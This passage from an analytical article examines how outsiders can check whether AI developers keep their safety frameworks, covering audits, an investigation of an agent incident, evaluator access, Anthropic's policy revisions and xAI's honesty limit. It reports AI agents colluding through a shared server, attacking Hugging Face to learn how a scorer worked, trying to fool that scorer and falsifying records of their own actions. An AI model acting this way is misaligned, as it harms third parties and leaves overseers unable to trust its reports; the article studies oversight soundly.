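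Such auditors would need to see much more than a finished model. Depending on the purpose of the audit, Brundage and colleagues propose giving them access to staff, the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read some material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

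They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
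- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the top level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

To learn whether a developer's practice has changed, an outsider would probably need an audit at AAL-2 or higher. An audit of one system could easily overlook a missed test or an overruled safety team, because these are facts about the company.

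Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or incident, and automatically monitor the systems that change fastest.

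Many experts back the proposal, but some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their interest doesn't invalidate the argument, but it is a reason to examine how the auditors' own incentives would work. There is little evidence on this so far because outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks are still limited, according to the International AI Safety Report.

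### What investigators found inside OpenAI

An incident can give outsiders more access to a company than any routine test. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports what they learned in six days on the premises.

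OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a server for installing software, which did not hide users' activity from one another. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

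The investigators could also explain why it happened. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

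Even a careful comparison of the Preparedness Framework's versions could not have revealed that the isolation of OpenAI's agents had failed, because a document can only state that a company isolates its agents. Discovering the failure required the agents' messages, around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

The amount of access greatly affected the findings. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit it had supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues write that the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If the work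 had ended after two days, the public would have received a much poorer report that could still have been called an independent investigation.

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed to its seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. None of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI had complied with the Preparedness Framework, so the report gives no verdict on that. The report is strong evidence that a control failed in July, but it covers no earlier period to compare with July.

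OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

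Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). This was far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

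METR wants future investigators to be able to do this and to study training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped from test environments, fabricated results or did something their users did not want. METR proposes that independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst cases.

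### Staff disclosures

Employees can reveal things that no agreed list of questions covers, such as a test that a team skipped or a warning that a manager ignored. They can also speak without waiting for an incident. But an employee sees only part of the company, and accounts of its general atmosphere are hard to connect to a commitment. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, quote Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, recalling that colleagues described themselves as "underwater" and "constantly sprinting". That is a reason to ask whether Anthropic's tests suffered, but it doesn't show that any did.

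The most useful disclosures include a date, decision or document that others can check, but these are also the most likely to break a confidentiality rule. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

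Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Whoever is right, the dismissals could reduce the available evidence, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. If disclosures from a company stop, its practice may have improved or its staff may have become more cautious.

### What regulators can obtain

A regulator can demand records that a company would not volunteer. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, currently within 15 days. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A developer can therefore have a serious containment failure without having to report it, so an absence of incident reports is poor evidence of safe practice.

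Inquiries can uncover more but take longer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

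Readers of a complaint have to separate evidence of this kind from argument. The count came from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He still has to prove that claim, and no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

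Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate the models itself. The Commission could use this power, which outside readers lack, to request Birch's test dates. But the Act protects confidential information, so the public may never see the answer.

### Outside access in December 2026

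In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving these "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access could follow a model through training and see whether staff carried out the steps in the framework.

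Negotiations over the terms soon became difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that those it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and would redact only confidential information.

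Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. It acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled.

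On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It offered them some of the resources that its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
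- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

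Under these terms, the assessors can see less than an employee could. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo's publishing terms are better. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

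The more basic gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes all four. The assessments may produce excellent evidence about the models and some of the safeguards, but outsiders will have little more evidence than before about whether OpenAI has kept to the Preparedness Framework. Even if Apollo's team began at once, its four months would last until March 2027.

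Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to criticize it gently. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement against Anthropic in November, said many safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared for their relationships or funding if they signed. He didn't name them, so nobody can check the claim, but it fits what Saurous described and what Wijk and colleagues wrote about their own drafting.

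Laws could reduce this dependence. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills that, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November he published proposals that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

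Under those proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that was not independent enough. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting developers pick their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Auditors would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. All of these changes need legislation, which California's legislators can introduce from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them on the recommendations from January.

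## Testing whether a revision only records existing practice

A developer accused of weakening its framework may reply that it only wrote down what it was already doing. That is sometimes true. The reply implies that the practice came before the revision, so outsiders can check it against whatever dates they have.

### The dating test

The test has three steps, applied to one changed commitment at a time:

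1. Date the practice. Find out when the developer began doing what the new text describes, not when it announced it.
2. Date the text. Note when the revision took effect and, if possible, when the company settled on it internally.
3. Ask whether behaviour changed before the revision, around the same time, or not at all, and compare it with what the new text requires.

The comparison in the third step matters because a developer may keep its practice unchanged and still write a rule that doesn't describe that practice. Alder did this when it adopted its six-month rule.

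| What happened to practice | Does the new text match it? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| It reached its current level before the revision and stayed there | Yes | A recording revision |
| It did not change | No, the text asks for less | The revision created slack |
| It did not change | No, the text asks for more | An unimplemented tightening |
| It changed at the revision or soon after | Yes | The rule changed behaviour, or one decision produced both |

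A policy's publication date can be misleading. Anthropic posted a new policy on reporting non-compliance on its website on 24 March 2026, but it had released the policy to staff in February. Someone who relied on the posting date would think that anything staff did under the policy in early March came before the rule.

A company may also start following a rule while still drafting it, and then the practice comes first even though the rule is the reason for it. The same can happen with a looser rule, if staff expect it and act on it early. So the claim that a revision only recorded existing practice is false if the behaviour changed only after the revision, but an earlier change doesn't prove the claim true.

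### Anthropic's evaluation interval

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Version 2.0, from 15 October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy alongside the new version, and the review listed four shortfalls.

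| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| The latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline | Lengthened the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | Clarified the text |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
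| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required buffer for sixfold further scaling | Replaced the buffer with a more general requirement |

Anthropic dealt with three of the four by changing or clarifying the text. It changed what its staff did only in response to the missing techniques.

The new six-month interval did much more than record the lapse. Three months is about 91 days, so the late round came after about 94 days. A revision that only recorded this would have set the limit at 94 or 95 days, but six months is about 182. Anthropic ended a small breach, as Birch did when it relaxed its own three-month rule, but it also gave itself nearly three months of slack.

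Anthropic gave a reason for changing its schedule rather than claiming to record existing practice. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This argument is reasonable, and Stein-Perlman (2024), an outside critic, partly accepted it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says that six months seemed fine for now, but that Stein-Perlman would become uncomfortable with it as models got closer to being dangerous.

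Stein-Perlman's main objection was that the new rule might not guarantee a test every six months. Anthropic promised to "routinely" make a preliminary assessment to check whether six months of improvements have accumulated or effective compute has grown fourfold. It must do a comprehensive assessment only if either has happened. But the policy doesn't define "routinely". If Anthropic makes a preliminary assessment every two months, one might come after five and a half months, too early to require a comprehensive assessment, and the next would come after seven and a half.

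An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant testing at least every six months. Another commenter thought the six-month limit now applied to when testing starts, whereas the old one applied to when it finished. The policy adds only that testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of the trigger. Completed rounds could therefore be seven or eight months apart and still comply with the text, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that.

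Release dates give a rough indication of whether the actual interval between evaluations grew. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes evaluations of both, so those rounds were probably about three months apart. That is close to the old pace, which suggests that testing had not slowed by the spring of 2025.

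Release dates are weak evidence of how often Anthropic tested its models, though. Tests come before a release by an unknown number of weeks, and a new model usually needs testing whatever the calendar rule is, so a company that releases models often will have short gaps between tests under either interval. The calendar rule matters most for models already in use, which can become more capable through better prompting and tools without a new release. Outsiders can't tell from release dates how often Anthropic retested those models, or whether the rounds of testing became more thorough, which was the reason for the change. To find out, they would need Anthropic to publish the start and finish dates of every comprehensive assessment, and they would need to know which techniques its staff used each time.

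### When practice falls after the text is written

Practice can also match a new rule at first and decline later. Anthropic's policy describes stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include a standard for preventing misuse and a security standard for preventing theft of a model's weights. Anthropic expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security.

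In May 2024, before version 2.0, Anthropic said that around 8% of its staff worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected this share to grow, according to a statement that Stein-Perlman quotes. When it activated ASL-3 a year later, it reported 5.2%. The range in the policy fitted Anthropic's practice when the policy was written, and the share then fell almost to the bottom of that range but stayed within it.

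Security may not have gotten worse. The share can fall even as the team grows, if the rest of the company grows faster, and the two figures may not count the same jobs. But someone who stopped collecting evidence on the day of the revision would have missed the decline.

### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the same security standard by amending a footnote. In the earlier version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new version, it promises controls against "basic" insider risk and excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state is involved.

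Anthropic's version 2.2 defines basic and sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access, so an engineer who can make that request counts as sophisticated even if he has no skill at theft. About a week after the amendment, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

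Anthropic announced the change and called it minor. ASL-3 exists partly because a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. For the other danger, models that can automate AI research, it expected the harm to come mostly from sabotage by the AI itself. Anthropic was arguing that the old target was higher than it needed to be, which leaves open whether its security had ever met that target.

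On one reading, the footnote described the security Anthropic already had. Some staff had apparently thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought the company had never aimed that high. If the security team had always worked to the lower standard, the footnote made the text match its practice.

On the other reading, Anthropic lowered the target because it was about to miss it. The company changed the wording about a week before launching the first model under the standard. If it had meant to protect the weights from engineers with access but couldn't do so in time, the new footnote would have let it declare the standard met on schedule.

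The security measures that Anthropic described at activation fit either reading. They included more than 100 new controls. Under one of these, two-party control, an employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. This provides some protection against the people the footnote had just excluded. But Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Outside auditors had also suggested important improvements to the initial design, but the public did not learn what they were.

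Both readings imply that Anthropic's security was the same on 15 May as on 13 May, so testing its defences on those days could not show which reading is right, but internal plans could. If plans from early 2025 already left out protection against staff with access to the weights, the footnote recorded existing practice. If they included controls against such staff that the team later dropped, Anthropic lowered its target. An audit finding from shortly before 14 May that identified this gap would also point to a lowered target.

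Whether Anthropic was ever in breach depends on the date it concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the old wording applied for at least a few days, and Anthropic needed either security that met it or temporary measures that gave the same assurance. The public knows neither that date nor the number of employees who can request access to the weights, which determines the size of the exclusion.

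### How the footnote became a defence

The footnote mattered in a dispute six months later. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the policy, Anthropic commits to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

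Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. According to Habryka, he later added that the May footnote addressed the concern. A colleague of Clinton's argued that the scenario was out of scope because, under a common definition, people at a partner company who have authorised access count as insiders. Habryka said he had asked between five and fifteen people, and none of them read "insider" that way. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but said he would push for clearer wording.

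The exchange shows how much the footnote changed, though Habryka may be wrong about the risk and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The old wording excluded only insiders compromised by a state. An Amazon executive stealing a model for Amazon would not fit that description, so Anthropic could not have used the exclusion to answer him, even with a broad definition of "insider". It would have had to argue that its controls already covered "most" insider risk, or admit a gap.

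Anthropic's policy also lets its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide how to resolve unintended ambiguities. An outsider who interprets a vague exclusion differently cannot overrule them.

### Risk Reports and briefings that came before the rule

Revisions that raise a written standard to match existing practice are easier to find than those that lower it, because companies like to publicise good practice. Anthropic's clearest example began with a rule in its 2025 policy that did not yet apply. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it had reduced them.

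Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, so the policy did not require the document. But when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It made that promise because the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and the judgment was more subjective than Anthropic liked. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 made Risk Reports part of the policy.

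Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards also served as an earlier example to work from. Anthropic calls it a "proto-Risk Report" and says that producing it was useful inside the company and for informing the public. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it was already running trials of external review, although such review was not yet required for its models.

Version 3.0 includes a commitment to Risk Reports that version 2.2 did not, but the dates show that part of it recorded work Anthropic was already doing. The February report covered sabotage by one model. Version 3.0 requires reports on all of Anthropic's released models and the overall level of risk, and it requires one every three to six months. Those requirements went beyond earlier practice, and only later evidence can show whether Anthropic met them.

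The two-week gap is also too short to prove that the practice arose independently of the rule. Anthropic must have been drafting version 3.0 when it published the February report, and may have used the report to try out the new rule. The promise it made with Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because it came earlier and Anthropic gave a separate reason for it.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, is a smaller and less certain case. Anthropic says it "formalizes a requirement" to regularly brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. The word "formalizes" suggests that the briefings were already happening, and the 2025 policy already required Anthropic to give the Trust its reports on models and safeguards before a release. But the wording is Anthropic's own, and dated records of earlier briefings would be much stronger evidence. The same revision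 allowed the Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic presented those powers as new, so the relevant evidence is whether the Trust uses them.

### Comparable cases at other developers

OpenAI's 2025 revision, by contrast, weakened its promise of access for outside researchers and governments. If the revision had only recorded the end of government access, that access should already have stopped. But the UK's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.5 a year later. The new text therefore seems to require less access than OpenAI gives, which puts the revision closer to Alder than to Birch. A single test doesn't show whether OpenAI gave outsiders less access overall.

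OpenAI may soon also provide an upward case, since it is preparing a framework to codify its new training practices. If the framework requires only the measures OpenAI described in November 2026, it will, by OpenAI's own account, only record existing practice. That description is worth saving now because it shows what OpenAI said it was doing before the framework existed.

For some other revisions, the test mainly shows what evidence is missing. Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions, and the dates of past discussions could show whether they were already yearly. Meta deleted the words "match or", but we would need to know whether it had already stopped applying its framework to models that only equalled the frontier. Google DeepMind removed "2x" in version 3.0, and it would help to know whether staff had ever measured the acceleration of AI research against that figure.

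### Why good compliance may mean little

A developer that promises only what it already does should have an excellent compliance record. Political scientists had a similar problem with treaties. Some found that states generally complied with them although hardly anyone enforced them, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and that most treaties require only slightly more than the states would have done anyway.

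They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her count doesn't allow for the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

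Downs and his co-authors call the missing quantity the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The same idea works for a framework:

depth = requirement − practice expected without the rule

Depth compares a requirement with what the developer would do without it, while the margin compares it with what the developer actually does. Suppose Birch would run 2.4 rounds of tests a year without any rule. A rule that requires two rounds has no depth, and Birch will comply without changing anything. A rule that requires four has a depth of 1.6, and Birch must either run more tests or break the rule. If Birch moves to four rounds, its margin is zero, but the rule has added 1.6 rounds a year. A rule that only recorded Birch's existing 2.4 rounds would also leave a margin of zero, but it would add no rounds.

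Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without a rule. For treaties, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation at signing, or by projecting the earlier trend forward. For a framework, the equivalents are the developer's practice just before the revision and the trend in that practice. The trend is the better baseline for Anthropic's Risk Reports, because the company was already publishing increasing amounts of this kind of material before version 3.0.

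The treaty argument also suggests that demanding rules need stronger enforcement. In a model where two countries start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and his co-authors find that the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. AI developers write their own rules and can change them without anyone else's agreement, so they have more freedom than states to choose rules that are easy to keep.

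Some rules in frameworks do have depth. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard before it had the safeguards to meet it, and says that the need to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. This is the company's own account, but the order of events supports it. A rule with no depth can also become useful later, if it stops a developer from cutting back on a practice the developer once followed willingly. California's penalties make it more likely that a rule will have this effect. But until the developer wants to cut back, perfect compliance is not evidence that the rule has changed anything.

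### "We only wrote down what we do"

A developer can say that a revision only records existing practice when it adds good practice to its framework, which gives outsiders a new standard to hold it to. It can also say this when it weakens a commitment it was not meeting, which removes a standard outsiders already had.

Anthropic could report a three-day lapse in 2024 only because it had a three-month rule. Under the new interval, a round of tests that finished after 94 days would have been on time, as would one that finished after 180. If Anthropic reported no more late tests, a reader could not tell whether it had become more punctual or had only given itself more time.

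The loss also affects employees. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff can report possible non-compliance anonymously, and the company promises to investigate their reports and tell the board about substantial cases. An employee who noticed a five-month gap between evaluations could have used this process to report a breach of the old rule, but under the new one he could only raise a concern about the risk.

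So the defence that practice did not change on the day can be true without justifying the revision, because it does not explain why the developer changed the text to match its practice instead of following the text. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and explained its longer interval, and readers can weigh that explanation. But it could instead have kept the three-month rule, allowed extensions for better testing, and published the reason each time it used one.

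## Testing whether a stricter rule was carried out

When a developer adds a demanding rule to its framework, evidence of whether it follows the rule comes only once the rule requires it to do something. That may take months, so comparing practice just before and just after the revision can miss this evidence.

### The trigger test

Most strict rules are conditional: if some event occurs, the developer must act. An outsider can test such a rule in three steps:

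1. Find the trigger. Copy the exact condition from the version in force at the time, along with any exceptions elsewhere in the document.
2. Find an occasion that met the condition, such as a release, a test score or a date.
3. Look for the required action, and check when the developer took it.

Suppose Birch promises that whenever one of its models scores above 60 on a hacking test, an outside firm will examine the model's safeguards within 30 days.

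| What happened | Status of the rule |
|---|---|
| A model scored 70, and the firm examined it on day 20 | Carried out |
| A model scored 70, and 30 days passed without an examination | Broken |
| A model scored 58 normally and 70 with extra tools, and Birch claims that only the 58 counts | Trigger disputed |
| A model scored 70 ten days ago, and the firm has not examined it yet | Not yet due |
| No model has scored above 60 | Never triggered |
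| A model scored 70 two months ago, and Birch has published nothing about an examination | Unknown |

A stricter rule has definitely not been carried out only if the developer has broken it. If no model has triggered the rule, there is no basis for Birch to cite it as proof of good compliance or for critics to call it an empty promise.

A trigger that is a calendar date or a score on a named test leaves almost no room for argument, while a phrase such as "material increase in performance" leaves a lot. The developer usually decides whether a condition like that applies.

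### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest example of a broken rule comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" to be deployed (xAI, 2025).

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In an example from AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model neutrally to find out what it believes. If the marketing assistant's answer contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can meet the 50% limit without being honest very often. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63% of questions and was honest on 14%.

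Eight days after the date on the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a small model for writing software. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1* reproduces the announcement, which offered the model free through GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other coding tools. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit. To comply, xAI could have withheld the model, trained it to lie less or changed the rule before releasing it.

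xAI's defence was that it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. That goes further than xAI did. The model card never mentions the threshold, and argues only that the result was not worrying.

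Neither version of the defence is convincing. xAI wrote in the same card that it had run most of the safety tests used on Grok 4, its general-purpose model, because people could use the coding model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as a coding model does, than when it only chats.

xAI included an exception to the limit near the end of the framework, so AI Lab Watch's claim that the limit applied "full stop", whatever the model's abilities or purpose, is slightly too strong. For some types of release, xAI wrote, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Its example was giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted parties who would use it for defence. xAI could have tried to invoke this exception for Grok Code Fast 1, but the release broke the rule on any ordinary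 reading. xAI did not weigh benefits against the MASK result in the card, and a free release through popular coding tools is very different from the example.

The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported the violation in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told the outlet that xAI was trying to violate its policy quietly. But xAI did publish the score that revealed the violation. It left out the limit, so readers had to check the score against the policy to notice the problem.

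The violation is better evidence of xAI's attitude to its own rules than of how dangerous the model was. AI Lab Watch considers MASK nearly irrelevant to catastrophic risk, because the benchmark measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular conclusion. A model with secret goals might behave honestly during the test to get deployed.

xAI's framework had a second numerical limit, on which the evidence is missing. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a benchmark that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 reports that the model answered essentially none of the harmful requests in xAI's standard refusal test. That test covers many kinds of serious crime, and xAI does not state a result for the SecureBio benchmark. The status of this rule is unknown.

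### What xAI did with the limit afterwards

Other xAI models came in just below the MASK limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 for Grok 4 Fast. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released after the coding model. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the threshold only makes sense if it is a dishonesty rate.)

Two scores so close to 50% might mean that xAI had begun training its models to meet the limit, or they might be a coincidence. Two models are too few to tell. If xAI did train towards the limit, the scores would be less informative, because a model can learn to do well on one test without becoming more honest elsewhere.

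On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new version called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It kept the MASK limit word for word and did not add an exemption for coding models. If xAI had believed all along that the limit did not cover such models, the revision was an obvious chance to say so.

Six months later, xAI dropped the 1-in-20 limit. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to use "a set of benchmarks" for the risk of losing control, but does not name them or give a passing score. xAI now decides whether each risk is acceptable using "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

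The new version is stricter in some respects. It requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it allows xAI to continue developing a model or to release it only if xAI judges the risks acceptable. Overall judgment may also be a better method than one weak benchmark. But the old version had a numerical limit that an outsider could check a model against in a minute, and the new version has no comparable number. If xAI released another model that scored 71.9%, the score alone would not establish a violation.

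### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long coding tasks and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" among the consequences of High cyber capability. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives or works against its developer.

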